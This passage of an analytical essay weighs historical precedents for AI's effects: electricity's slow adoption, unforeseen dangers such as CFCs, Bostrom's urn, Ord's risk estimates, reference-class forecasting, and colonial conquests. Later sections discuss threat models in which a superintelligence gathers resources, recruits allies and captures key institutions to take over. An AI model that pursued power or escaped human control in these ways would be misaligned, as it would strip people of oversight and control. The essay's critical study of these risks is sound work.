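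The two AI measures in the study, chess programs and image recognition, improved fairly smoothly. With only two measures, this is weak evidence that AI will continue to improve smoothly, and it is no evidence that AI's effects will be small. A list of broken records also doesn't show how often inventions go on to transform the world.

### Why electricity took so long

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI may matter as much as electricity, but they expect its effects to take decades. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they describe four stages between an invention and its benefits. Researchers improve the models, companies turn them into products, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws adapt. Better models speed up the first stage but do little for the last two.

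At least half of US factories had no electricity until 1919, three decades after the first working alternating-current motor was invented, according to Axios' *There is no productivity crisis, experts say* (2018). The economic historian Paul David, quoted in *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, attributed the delay to old factories that still worked. Their owners had built them around steam or water power and would have lost money by replacing them.

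At first, many factory owners swapped the central steam engine for an electric motor that turned the same shafts and belts. The big gains came in the 1920s, when they gave each machine its own motor and could arrange the factory floor to suit the work.

Chicago Booth's *Why Hasn’t Technology Sped Up Productivity?* reports that steam took nearly 50 years to show up in US productivity. A Goldman Sachs economist puts the delay for computers at 15 years (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman economist offers a reality check on AI adoption*). The two cases are good evidence that important technologies usually take a long time to raise productivity. But the delay for computers was less than a third as long as the delay for steam, so these examples do not establish that AI will need several decades.

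### How fast is AI spreading?

AI reached people far faster than electricity did. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* notes that ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, and concludes that people are adopting AI faster than most technologies in history. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that by May 2026, 62% of Americans surveyed reported using generative AI.

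Narayanan and Kapoor object that having access to a tool is different from relying on it. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users were using them on any given day. In a talk at the World Bank, Narayanan said that about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

Figures for businesses vary widely. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 18% of firms used AI in at least one part of the business between November 2025 and January 2026. The share is 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees, because large firms are more likely to use AI. Most firms that used AI did so in three or fewer areas, such as marketing.

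*NBER Study Finds "No Productivity Impact" from AI So Far* (2026) reports a much higher rate, around 70%, from a survey of firms in four countries. However, over 80% of the firms surveyed said AI had made no difference to their productivity or employment over the previous three years. Both surveys fit the view that firms are trying AI widely but have not yet reorganised around it.

The abilities of AI models have risen much faster. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and measures how often the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent initially scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for the next-best models in its comparison.

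Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI's effects would be slow even if its abilities kept advancing rapidly. A sixteenfold rise on the index with less than one extra percentage point of productivity growth is roughly what they would expect. Christiano would also expect this shortly before an explosion, when the automated part of the economy is growing quickly but is still tiny.

Revenue is a better test than the number of users, because people rarely keep paying for something they don't use. Anthropic's revenue rose twelvefold in a year, from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported. But $17 billion is less than a tenth of 1% of the world economy's quarterly output. The company's quarterly growth also slowed from about 144% to about 47%, though even at the slower rate its revenue would more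 than quadruple in a year.

The comparison with electricity is weakest for the work that the Remote Labor Index measures. A factory owner who wanted the full benefit of electric motors had to rebuild the factory. Someone who hires a freelancer to design a brochure sends a description and gets back a file, and could do the same with an AI. The main obstacle is reliability, since a client whose AI fails on more than half of its projects has to check everything and often start again. If that failure rate keeps falling, this kind of work could shift from freelancers to AI within a few years.

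Hospitals, courts and building sites will probably take longer, for the reasons Narayanan and Kapoor give. They point out that US air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the drawbacks of keeping it are obvious.

AI's eventual effects could be large even if adoption is slow. Electricity took decades to spread and still changed almost every home and workplace in rich countries. A slow transition would give people more time to notice problems and fix them, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor find the prospect reassuring. The extra time helps most with harms that grow as more people use a technology. It helps much less with a technology like the atomic bomb, which destroyed two cities within a month of its first test, when only one country had it.

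## Can past technologies warn of dangers nobody has foreseen?

According to the large impacts argument, AI will change a great deal, so it may bring dangers nobody can name yet. One way to check this inference is to look at when somebody first warned about inventions that did harm. Leaded petrol, nuclear weapons and CFCs (gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans) have well-documented histories, and only the harm from CFCs took everyone by surprise.

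### Who saw the danger coming?

| Danger | First use | First warning | Wide recognition | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead in petrol | 1923 | 1922 | 1960s and 1970s | Countries phased it out between the 1970s and 2021 |
| CFCs destroying ozone | About 1930 | 1974 | 1985 | Governments agreed in 1987 to cut production |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | 1933 | 1945 | Only partial: treaties have helped keep the number of nuclear states to nine |
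| A nuclear explosion igniting the air | 1945 (first test) | 1942 | Never | None needed, because it could not happen |

In 1921 the engineer Thomas Midgley and his colleagues at General Motors found that adding a lead compound to petrol stopped engines from knocking. People had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, and in 1922 American health scientists warned that exhaust fumes could harm people on busy streets. Several workers died making the additive in 1924. Sales stopped for a while, but an official committee found no good reason for a ban. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson showed how much industry had increased the lead in people's bodies. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

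Midgley also led the team that developed CFCs in 1928. They seemed much safer than the gases in earlier refrigerators, which were poisonous or could catch fire. CFCs hardly react with anything, so they are harmless in a kitchen. For the same reason, they last long enough to drift into the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine that destroys ozone. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked this out in 1974. In 1985, British scientists reported that the ozone layer over Antarctica was thinning each spring far more than anyone had predicted.

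The physicist Leo Szilard foresaw nuclear weapons twelve years before anyone had one. As Bostrom recounts in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Szilard read in a newspaper in September 1933 that Ernest Rutherford, a founder of nuclear physics, had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the chain reaction. He asked other physicists not to publish on the subject, and he and Albert Einstein later wrote to warn President Roosevelt. The US government responded by building the bomb as fast as it could, so an early warning does not always make people safer.

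People also feared a nuclear disaster that never happened. In 1942, Edward Teller worried that the heat of a nuclear explosion might start a self-sustaining reaction in the surrounding air or water. Robert Oppenheimer ordered calculations, which indicated that it would not, and the first nuclear test in 1945 confirmed them.

A later calculation, for the 1954 Castle Bravo test of a hydrogen bomb, went badly wrong. Scientists predicted an explosion of 6 megatons and were confident that it would fall between 4 and 8, but it was 15. They had assumed that only one of the two kinds of lithium in the bomb would add to the explosion, but the other kind added even more. Fallout poisoned people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Bostrom considers it lucky that the scientists made their mistake about Castle Bravo and not about igniting the atmosphere. The error shows that experts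 can be far too sure of the range they predict, though it doesn't show that the earlier calculation about the atmosphere was unreliable.

### How surprising were the surprises?

The philosopher Toby Ord and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky have both used nuclear physics to show how badly experts predict new technology. *Failures in technology forecasting?*, a reply to them, argues that the cases are less clear than they suggest. Rutherford may have played down nuclear energy on purpose. Enrico Fermi, who later ran the first nuclear reactor, called a chain reaction a "remote possibility", but when asked what he meant, he said 10%, an estimate that one success doesn't prove wrong. The reply adds that people remember spectacular failures, so a few famous ones cannot show how often experts are wrong.

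A commenter on *Failures in technology forecasting?* argues that even hand-picked cases can be informative. If aeroplanes and nuclear weapons are among the hundred most important inventions, and both surprised nearly everyone, then at least 2% of the most important inventions were surprises. The arithmetic is right, but 2% is low, and it counts unexpected inventions rather than unforeseen dangers. People can expect an invention without foreseeing its dangers, or foresee the dangers of an invention they don't expect to be built.

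The table supports the claim that people respond slowly more than the claim that they cannot see dangers coming. Scientists warned about leaded petrol before it went on sale, yet it stayed on sale somewhere in the world for almost a century. The people in charge of developing nuclear weapons understood that they were building something terrible.

CFCs are the best example of an unforeseen danger, but they don't fit the large impacts argument well. They improved refrigerators but came nowhere near transforming the economy, so the size of their benefits was a poor guide to the size of their dangers. A defender of the argument could reply that the industrial revolution consisted of thousands of such inventions, each with a small chance of causing unforeseen harm, so a transformation that produced more inventions would produce more of these harms.

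### Bostrom's urn

Bostrom makes a similar argument by comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones do some harm or have mixed effects. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. They have drawn many balls, mostly white and none black. Bostrom attributes the absence of black balls to luck, because people have not been especially careful about what they invent.

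Nuclear weapons could have been what Bostrom calls a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Making a nuclear bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made one from a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. Leo Szilard, who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, could not have kept such a secret for long. Even if only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, the world would have had thousands of such people. Nobody could have known in 1933 that a bomb would require materials so hard to produce.

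Bostrom's *vulnerable world hypothesis* is that if technology keeps developing, people will eventually gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless they govern themselves very differently. At present, police cannot reliably stop small groups from doing terrible things, countries cannot reliably solve problems that require global cooperation, and people's motives vary widely. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as killing 15% of the world's population or cutting the world economy by more than half for over a decade. The hypothesis could therefore be true even if no invention ever caused human extinction.

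He describes four ways in which a technology could bring this about.

| What goes wrong | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|
| Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people are enough | Nuclear bombs that anyone can make at home |
| Powerful countries gain a strong reason to attack first | Submarines that an enemy can track, so neither side can count on hitting back |
| Huge numbers of people each do a little harm | A climate so sensitive that ordinary emissions warm it by 15 or 20 °C |
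| An invention turns out to have a hidden flaw | A physics experiment that converts the Earth into an exotic form of matter |

If one important invention in a thousand were a black ball, the chance of drawing at least one would be about 10% over the next hundred inventions and about 63% over the next thousand. AI could itself be a black ball, or it could help people draw from the urn faster. AI Impacts lists the second possibility as a separate argument, that AI would speed up the development of other catastrophic technologies and give more people access to them.

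The figure of one in a thousand is made up, however, and the urn comparison doesn't provide a better one. Bostrom says it is an open question whether there is a black ball, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that there isn't. The comparison also leaves out that researchers choose which problems to work on rather than picking at random. It treats each ball's colour as fixed, but Bostrom accepts that a technology may be ruinous only until someone invents a defence against it. Whether a new virus is a black ball may therefore depend on whether vaccines came first.

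### Ord's estimate

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord estimates that there is about a 1 in 30 chance that a human-made danger nobody has foreseen will cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* points out that this is one of the highest figures in his table. Ord gives nuclear war and climate change about 1 in 1,000 each, and he gives 1 in 50 to a group of other human-made dangers that includes nanotechnology and lasting dystopias. Only AI that does not share human values gets a higher figure, 1 in 10.

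Ord's 1 in 30 is a personal judgement, not a calculation. He asks readers to imagine scientists in 1930 listing the existential risks of the next hundred years, and says they would have missed most of the ones in his book. The discovery of new risks does not seem to have slowed, and human power is still growing, so he expects more surprises. He says his estimates should show the right order of magnitude but could each easily be off by a factor of three, which gives a range from about 1 in 90 to 1 in 10 for unforeseen dangers.

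*Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* describes even this range as surprisingly narrow and suggests that uncertainty about the order of magnitude may be appropriate. That seems right, since the dangers in this category are unknown by definition. Ord also can't estimate their probability from past frequency, as actuaries do with house fires, because there are no past existential catastrophes to count.

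The 1930 exercise is good evidence that new dangers will keep appearing, but much weaker evidence of how bad they will be. The scientists of 1930 would have missed both nuclear war and engineered pandemics, and Ord thinks engineered pandemics are far more dangerous. It would take more than thirty surprises in the next century, each about as dangerous as he thinks nuclear war is, to add up to 1 in 30, but one as dangerous as he thinks engineered pandemics are would be enough.

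The 1 in 30 also can't be used as an estimate of AI's unforeseen dangers, because Ord gives AI its own figure and the unforeseen category covers every other technology people might invent in a century. The estimate bears on AI mainly if AI leads to many of those inventions, as some writers expect.

### A century of inventions in ten years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to do the work of human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. To show what this might be like, they imagine all the events of 1925 to 2025 taking place in the decade after 1925.

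In the compressed history, the first nonstop flight across the Pacific is in late 1925. Scientists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test a bomb around 200 days later, in early 1927. The Second World War lasts about seven months. The Cuban Missile Crisis begins in late 1928 and lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that if the president and his advisers had been forced to decide within 24 hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

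If everything sped up equally, including people's thoughts, the same events would just happen faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore offer a second version in which technology changes as it did between 1925 and 2025, but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. People would have a tenth of the time to think about the same inventions and deal with them.

Thirteen years passed between the first warning about CFCs and the agreement to cut their production. If technology moved ten times as fast while scientists and diplomats worked at their usual pace, those thirteen years would contain 130 years' worth of new technology. Ozone loss was slow enough for people to notice it, argue about it and act, but a faster danger could have done most of its damage by the time diplomats met.

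Drawing a hundred balls from the urn in ten years instead of a hundred years makes each year about ten times as risky, but it does not make any ball more likely to be black. The total risk goes up only if the faster pace leaves people less able to handle what they draw. MacAskill and Moorhouse emphasise this possibility, but they do not argue that progress at this speed would be worse overall than progress at the usual rate.

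Their conclusion depends on AI research labour growing extremely fast, and the evidence for economic growth on that scale is still weak. They expect fields that rely on pure reasoning to speed up most and fields that need slow experiments to speed up least. The past year fits this pattern so far, with impressive results in mathematics and much smaller changes in productivity. Mathematical proofs are also among the safest things a research boom could produce.

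AI Impacts notes that AI could also help people take part in decisions more quickly. An AI adviser that could correctly summarise 500 pages of intelligence reports in a minute would have been very useful to Kennedy. But he would still have needed time to decide whether to trust it, and the Soviet leaders would have needed time to reply.

### How can someone predict a loss without knowing the moves?

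MacAskill and Moorhouse name many specific dangers, such as new bioweapons and swarms of insect-sized drones. Other writers think that a specific list is unnecessary if AI becomes an opponent. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky argues that you can believe Garry Kasparov is better at chess than a lesser grandmaster without being able to predict either player's next move. Believing this means that you expect Kasparov to win.

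Chess ratings show that the result of a game can be much easier to predict than its moves. Under the Elo system, every 400-point gap in rating multiplies the stronger player's odds by ten. Someone rated 1,750 points below Magnus Carlsen therefore faces odds of 10 to the power of 4.375, or about 24,000 to 1. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal says the result of a game against Carlsen would depend more on whether Carlsen was drunk, but estimates a personal chance of 1 in 24,000.

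Suppose the weaker player could guess each of Carlsen's moves correctly one time in three, which is generous. The chance of guessing all 40 of his moves in a game would be about 1 in 12 billion billion. So the player could be more than 99.99% sure of losing without being able to predict how.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) applies this reasoning to a conflict between humans and a superintelligence. In its example, an Aztec warrior watches the first Spanish ship approach. A friend points out that a boat can hold only so many fighters and demands to know exactly how the strangers could win. To answer correctly, the warrior would have to guess that the strangers have a stick that kills people when pointed at them, and the friend would dismiss this as fantasy.

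Other examples come from technology. If a military adviser in 1825 learned that a portal to 2025 was about to open, he should expect to lose a fight with whoever came through. He might guess that future explosives would be ten times stronger, which is true but would hardly prepare anyone for nuclear weapons. Similarly, a blacksmith a thousand years ago could have built a simple refrigerator from a good enough plan. The machine would compress air, which heats it, run water past it to carry the heat away, and then let the air expand and cool. A blacksmith who did not know that gases behave this way could build the whole machine and still be astonished that the air came out cold.

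In a recent case, security researchers recovered a secret key from a phone by filming the power light of a speaker connected to the same USB hub. Different steps of the phone's calculation with the key draw slightly different amounts of power, which makes the light flicker in ways a camera can detect. Attackers with only human intelligence found this weakness, which most phone owners would never think to guard against.

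According to *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, Hernán Cortés defeated the Aztecs through good timing, carefully judged terror and alliances with peoples who resented Aztec rule, all of which the Aztecs would have understood. The essay still treats the conquest as a reason to worry about AI, because a small force with modest advantages overturned an empire. But the example gives less support to the idea that a winning strategy has to be one the losers could not imagine.

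Better weapons do not decide every battle either. In 1879, a Zulu army armed mostly with spears destroyed a British force that had rifles and artillery at Isandlwana, though Britain won the war within months. A commenter on *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* suggests that in a very uncertain world, greater intelligence might matter only on average over a long time, and might not settle a single struggle. For example, a brilliant meteorologist can hardly do better than anyone else at predicting the weather on a particular day next year. Starting positions matter too, since an amateur with enough extra pieces can beat a chess grandmaster.

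These are good reasons to doubt that a slightly more intelligent AI would be certain to win. They are less reassuring about a superintelligence that could wait, gather resources first, and try again after a defeat, as Britain did by sending more soldiers after it lost at Isandlwana.

### Would the opponent be playing against us?

Yudkowsky explains that he can predict the result of Kasparov's game because he knows what Kasparov wants. In the same essay, he describes a friend driving him to the airport through a city that Yudkowsky does not know. He cannot predict a single turn, but he is confident of arriving in time for his flight. He reasons the same way as in the chess example, but here the outcome he predicts is good.

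We can infer from an AI's skill only that it would probably get what it wanted. What it wanted need not conflict with what humans want, whereas the rules of chess make one player's win the other's loss.

Yudkowsky and Soares know this, and they argue separately that there would be a conflict before they discuss how a superintelligence would win it. They think it would have strange goals and would see humans as a threat because people could build a rival superintelligence. They think it would also want energy. If its factories multiplied until the only limit was the Earth's ability to shed heat, they could make the planet hot enough to boil the oceans, even if the AI had no hostility toward people.

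Unknown weaknesses are also more worrying when an opponent is looking for them. CFCs reached the ozone layer by accident, and most other industrial chemicals did not reach it. But a burglar tries the doors and then the windows, so a homeowner who doesn't know which one is loose has more reason to worry. Gwern makes a similar point about inventions in *Technology Forecasting*, arguing that pessimists show that one approach would be hard when only one of many approaches needs to work. If an attacker had ten independent routes, each with a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one would work would be about 65%.

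That calculation assumes that the routes are independent. If nine routes required the attacker to bribe the same guard, an honest guard would block them all. An AI's many possible routes to power might also depend on a few things, such as access to computers or to people willing to help it. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that such help would be hard to find. They describe an AI account on the social network X that asked for money to rent its own server, received $50,000 in Bitcoin from an investor and ended up with cryptocurrency worth tens of millions of dollars on paper.

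The large impacts argument involves no opponent, so it doesn't justify as much confidence as the chess example. Someone who has no idea what AI will want can still worry that it will have side effects, as CFCs did. But that is only a reason to think harm is more likely, which is a much weaker conclusion than expecting to lose.

### Is "large impact" too vague?

Some of the objections AI Impacts lists to the large impacts argument concern what "large" means. AI Impacts asks what AI's impact is being compared with. The baseline could be a world that never gets AI or a world that stays as it is now, but neither is likely to exist. AI Impacts also observes that thinking about scale works best for ruling things out, such as spending half an hour choosing a flavour of jam. It is much less helpful for deciding whether AI or, say, better government deserves more attention, since both are obviously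 big.

Another objection is that the large impacts argument would also count against ever leaving the house, since tiny actions can have enormous effects. Leaving a minute later may delay a stranger, who then meets a different partner and has a child who starts a war. But leaving later is just as likely to prevent a war as to cause one, so this gives no reason to stay at home. The large impacts argument is about changes that push in a more definite direction, such as making weapons cheaper or moving decisions from people to machines.

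The comparison with electricity producers, whose effects are also enormous, is harder to answer, but it supports the critics' case less than it first appears to. For most of its history, electricity has come mainly from burning fossil fuels, which is now one of the main causes of climate change. The chemist Svante Arrhenius worked out in 1896 that burning coal could warm the planet, but he thought the warmth would be pleasant. Electricity therefore carried a serious danger that hardly anyone worried about at the start. However, it has not come close to ending civilisation, and Ord puts the chance that climate change will cause an existential catastrophe this century at about 0.1%.

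People can reduce the vagueness by saying which features make a change dangerous. A change that is large, fast and hard to reverse gives more reason to worry than one that is only large. But each added feature needs its own evidence and leaves even fewer past cases to learn from.

### Would the argument condemn every powerful technology?

Antibiotics, anaesthetics and the printing press all changed the world, and someone could have warned that each might bring unforeseen dangers. The warning would have been partly right about antibiotics, which led to resistant bacteria, but it would still have been a very bad reason not to make penicillin.

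Defenders can reply that a raised chance of harm is a reason to look harder for danger, but only sometimes a reason to stop. A doctor watches a patient on a new drug more closely than a patient on aspirin, without assuming that the new drug is poison. The reply is sensible, but it concedes a lot, because an argument that recommends extra care with every major invention does not show that AI is unusually dangerous.

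To show that, someone would have to explain how AI differs from penicillin. Bostrom describes four ways a technology can devastate civilisation, which help identify the differences. Penicillin did not make it easy for one person to kill a city's population, and it gave no country a reason to attack first. AI might do both, by helping amateurs design diseases and by convincing a government that its rival was about to gain a permanent lead. This is a much better argument for treating AI differently, but it depends on naming particular routes to catastrophe, which the large impacts argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

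### What about unforeseen benefits and defences?

Technologies can have unforeseen benefits as well as unforeseen dangers. Even an optimist in 1930 would not have foreseen the internet or most of modern medicine. Someone who counts only the unforeseen dangers will therefore be too pessimistic about almost any invention.

Unforeseen benefits matter a great deal to whether people should build something, but they do not make an existential catastrophe less likely. Suppose a medicine has a 3% chance of killing you and a 97% chance of giving you ten extra years of life. Learning that it would give you twenty instead might persuade you to take it, but the chance that it kills you would still be 3%. Extinction would also end all future benefits, so no later invention could make up for it.

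Unforeseen defences do reduce the risk, and they helped with both of Midgley's inventions. Patterson discovered how widespread lead pollution was because it kept spoiling his measurements of the age of the Earth. James Lovelock invented a very sensitive gas detector in 1957 and later used it to find CFCs in the air far from any factory, which led Rowland to wonder what happened to them. Neither Patterson nor Lovelock had set out to protect anyone. Bostrom describes how nuclear-armed submarines that an enemy could not find made a first strike much less tempting, because the other side could always hit back.

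A defence helps only if it arrives in time. Lovelock's detector came almost thirty years after CFCs went on sale, which was soon enough because ozone loss built up slowly. The same delay would be far too long for a new disease that spread around the world in three months. Bostrom also suspects that nobody will invent a good defence against nuclear explosions themselves, so an unforeseen danger might have no remedy.

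MacAskill and Moorhouse want people to build some defences before they know exactly which dangers they will face. Their examples include stockpiles of advanced protective equipment, systems for spotting new diseases and indoor ultraviolet lamps that kill germs. A good mask would protect its wearer against many airborne diseases, including ones nobody has designed yet. It would do nothing about a danger like CFCs, so people preparing for unforeseen dangers still have to guess roughly what form those dangers will take.

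## Which past cases should AI be compared with?

Anyone who argues from the past has to choose which cases to use, and the choice can largely decide the conclusion. AI looks fairly safe when compared with penicillin and dangerous when compared with nuclear weapons, and writers can find reasons for either comparison. Philosophers have studied this problem since the nineteenth century. Forecasters have learned to manage it when they predict the cost of a road, because they can draw on hundreds of similar roads, but superintelligence has no close predecessors.

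### One event, many classes

The logician John Venn described what philosophers call the *reference class problem* in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). Every event belongs to many classes, and an outcome can be common in one class and rare in another. Suppose an insurer wants to know how likely a 60-year-old man who smokes and is a keen runner is to die within ten years. Perhaps 10% of men his age do, but 25% of smokers his age and 5% of keen runners his age. All three figures can be correct, and none is obviously the right one for him.

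Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher who defined probability as long-run frequency, recommended using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. The insurer should look for 60-year-old smokers who run. But if the records contain only eight of them, one more death raises the death rate by 12.5 percentage points. Narrowing the class makes the cases more alike but leaves fewer of them. This trade-off is at its worst for AI, because the narrowest class, AI far more capable than humans, has no members yet.

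Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem, which philosophers often treated as a flaw in Reichenbach's definition, also affects versions of the main rival theories, including the theory that a probability is a person's degree of belief. So someone who gives AI catastrophe a 5% chance still faces the problem, even if they call the 5% a personal judgement. We can still ask why it isn't 0.5% or 50%, and the answer will probably depend on which past cases the person had in mind.

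### Where the outside view works

In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, Kahneman recalls assembling a team in the 1970s to write a course on judgement and decision-making for Israeli high schools. After about a year, the members each wrote down how long they thought the rest would take. Their estimates ranged from 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's expert on curriculums, Seymour Fox, how similar teams had done. Fox said that about 40% had given up and that none of the others had finished in less than seven years. He also thought this team was slightly below average. It finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the course.

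Fox had known about the other teams but had not thought of them when he made his own estimate. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) argue that people tend to treat each problem as unique and to base their forecasts on their plans rather than on the statistics of the past, which makes them too optimistic.

Experiments support this. LessWrong Wiki's *Outside view* summarises one in which people who described exactly where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas. Those who gave only a date expected to finish four days before, on average. Both groups finished three days before, so the detailed plans made the forecasts less accurate.

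Governments have used the same idea to budget for transport. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, describes how British officials collected the final costs of 172 roads. Planners who wanted an 80% chance of staying within budget had to add 32% to their estimate. Consultants applied the equivalent figure for railways to a tram line in Edinburgh and got £400 million. The promoters had estimated about £320 million, which already included an allowance for optimism.

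These successes come from predictions about large numbers of similar tasks with clear results. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects*, a paper that Flyvbjerg co-wrote, adds that people learn to forecast well when they often face very similar problems and quickly learn the results, as meteorologists do. Flyvbjerg also accepts that the outside view can miss outcomes more extreme than any in the record, and that a good reference class is harder to find for an unfamiliar technology. Both limits apply to superintelligence because no country has ever built one, whereas a town planning its first tram can learn from other towns' trams.

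In an interview quoted in *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023), Kahneman recommended looking at the statistics for several reference classes when the right one is unclear. If they agree, the forecast is probably about right, and if they disagree, "you need to do some more thinking".

### Six comparisons

People have compared AI with at least six kinds of past case. One is a *general-purpose technology*, meaning one that spreads through the whole economy, as electricity did.

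| Comparison | What it predicts | Why AI fits | Why AI does not fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A more capable species | AI gains control, and what happens to people depends on it | AI may exceed people in the abilities that helped them gain control | People train AI, monitor it and can talk to it |
| A general-purpose technology | Large changes over decades, with people still in charge | AI is useful in almost every industry | Electric motors do not make plans |
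| A weapon | Governments race to get it, then try to limit who has it | A lead in AI could bring a military advantage | Most uses are civilian, and software is easier to copy than a bomb |
| Corporations and states | Serious abuses, which laws and rivals partly restrain | They pursue goals with abilities that no individual has | They depend on human workers, who can refuse or resign |
| Conquering societies | A small force takes over a much larger society | AI could exploit human divisions and recruit human allies | The conquerors were people, and they brought new diseases |
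| Failed predictions of doom | No catastrophe | People are again warning about the end of the world | Earlier warnings often had little expert support |

The six predictions disagree, so by Kahneman's rule they need more thought rather than averaging. An average would also give bad comparisons as much weight as good ones, and anyone could shift it by adding another comparison.

The comparison with corporations is less reassuring than it first looks. The economist Glen Weyl, who regards corporations and democracies as existing superintelligences, thinks people keep such systems safe by being part of them. According to the Harvard Gazette, he argues that digital systems become dangerous when engineers separate them from people, because they lose the feedback that keeps them stable. But the British East India Company, which was also run by people, began as a trading firm and ended up with its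 own army, taxes and laws across much of India. The British state, which was more powerful, brought the company under control by taking over its territories in 1858, after a huge rebellion. The Indians the company had ruled remained under foreign rule for another 89 years.

Failed predictions of doom are the weakest comparison. A commenter called taw argued on the forum LessWrong that belief in an AI-driven transformation belongs with other beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or evil, and claimed that these have been right 0% of the time. For predictions of human extinction, a 0% success rate was inevitable, because nobody would be left to record a correct one.

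The failed predictions also differ in how much support they had. In 2008, a man in Hawaii sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider because he feared it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists had studied the danger and agreed there was none. Researchers have reached no such agreement about AI, and some of the most prominent are worried. Another famous false alarm was the fear that computers would fail at the start of 2000. Little went wrong, partly because programmers had spent years fixing the computers.

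### The conquest of Mexico and Peru

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers. The Aztec Empire had millions of subjects, but many resented paying tribute, and the city-state of Tlaxcala had resisted the Aztecs for decades. The Tlaxcalans fought Cortés, then joined him. He entered the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, and took the emperor Moctezuma hostage. In June 1520 the Aztecs drove the Spaniards out, killing hundreds of them.

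Tlaxcala sheltered the survivors. The Europeans had brought smallpox, to which the Aztecs had no immunity. It then spread through Tenochtitlan and killed Moctezuma's successor within months of his taking power. Cortés besieged the city in 1521 with fewer than a thousand Spaniards and tens of thousands of local allies, and it fell after about three months.

The conquest of Peru followed a similar course. Many historians think that an epidemic from Europe killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac before any Spanish army arrived. His sons Huáscar and Atahualpa fought a civil war over the throne, and Atahualpa had just won when Francisco Pizarro arrived in 1532. Pizarro and 168 men captured Atahualpa by surprise at a meeting. Inca officials were used to obeying the emperor, so they kept following his orders and collected a huge ransom, but Pizarro executed him anyway. Although peoples who had suffered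 under the Incas joined the Spaniards, an independent Inca state survived in the mountains until 1572.

*Precedents for the Unprecedented* concludes from the Spanish conquest of Peru that an AI would need to capture only a few important positions, and could then use a society's own institutions to control it. This is a good lesson, and the conquests of the Aztecs and Incas are evidence that a small group can take over a large society. But they are not evidence that the more intelligent side wins, because the Aztecs and Incas were as intelligent as the Spaniards. The Spaniards had steel, horses, ships, a good deal of luck, and diseases they did not understand.

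The role of allies in Cortés's conquest applies to AI better than the role of disease. The Tlaxcalans reasonably sided with Cortés because they wanted to defeat the Aztecs, and he helped them do it. Similarly, a company or government might give an AI more authority than is wise because the AI would help it beat a rival. AI would not accidentally spread a deadly disease as the Spanish did, although a hostile AI might create one.

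Most colonies became independent, which suggests that a loss of control need not be permanent. But independence did not always return power to the people who had lost it. Mexico and Peru broke away in the 1820s after about three centuries of Spanish rule. People of Spanish descent led most of the fighting for independence and dominated the new governments, and the Aztec and Inca states were not restored. In Australia, settlers and their descendants came to outnumber Aboriginal people and still do. In India, however, the British were always a tiny minority, and Indians took over the government in 1947.

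Whether people could reverse an AI takeover may depend on how much the AI needed them. The British in India needed Indian soldiers, clerks and taxpayers, which gave Indians ways to resist. If AI could copy itself and run factories without people, its position would be more like that of the settlers in Australia, who depended less on the people they colonised. Colonised peoples could also learn to use their rulers' weapons and political ideas against them. People could do this with AI only if they could understand and use what it invented.

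### A catalogue of takeovers

Miller's *Precedents for the Unprecedented* lists historical cases for each of thirteen ways in which superintelligence could go wrong. The cases of takeover include the Norman conquest of England and the Bolsheviks' seizure of telephone exchanges and railway stations in 1917. In a more recent case, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the company's head, in November 2023, but most of the staff threatened to resign and he was back within five days.

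The catalogue also includes groups that sought power as a means to something else. The medieval Catholic Church wanted to save souls, but it fought kings for the right to appoint bishops, because bishops controlled land and courts. The US Department of Homeland Security began with counterterrorism and gained authority over immigration, cybersecurity and disaster response. Miller also includes cancer, which diverts the body's blood supply and evades the immune system without wanting anything.

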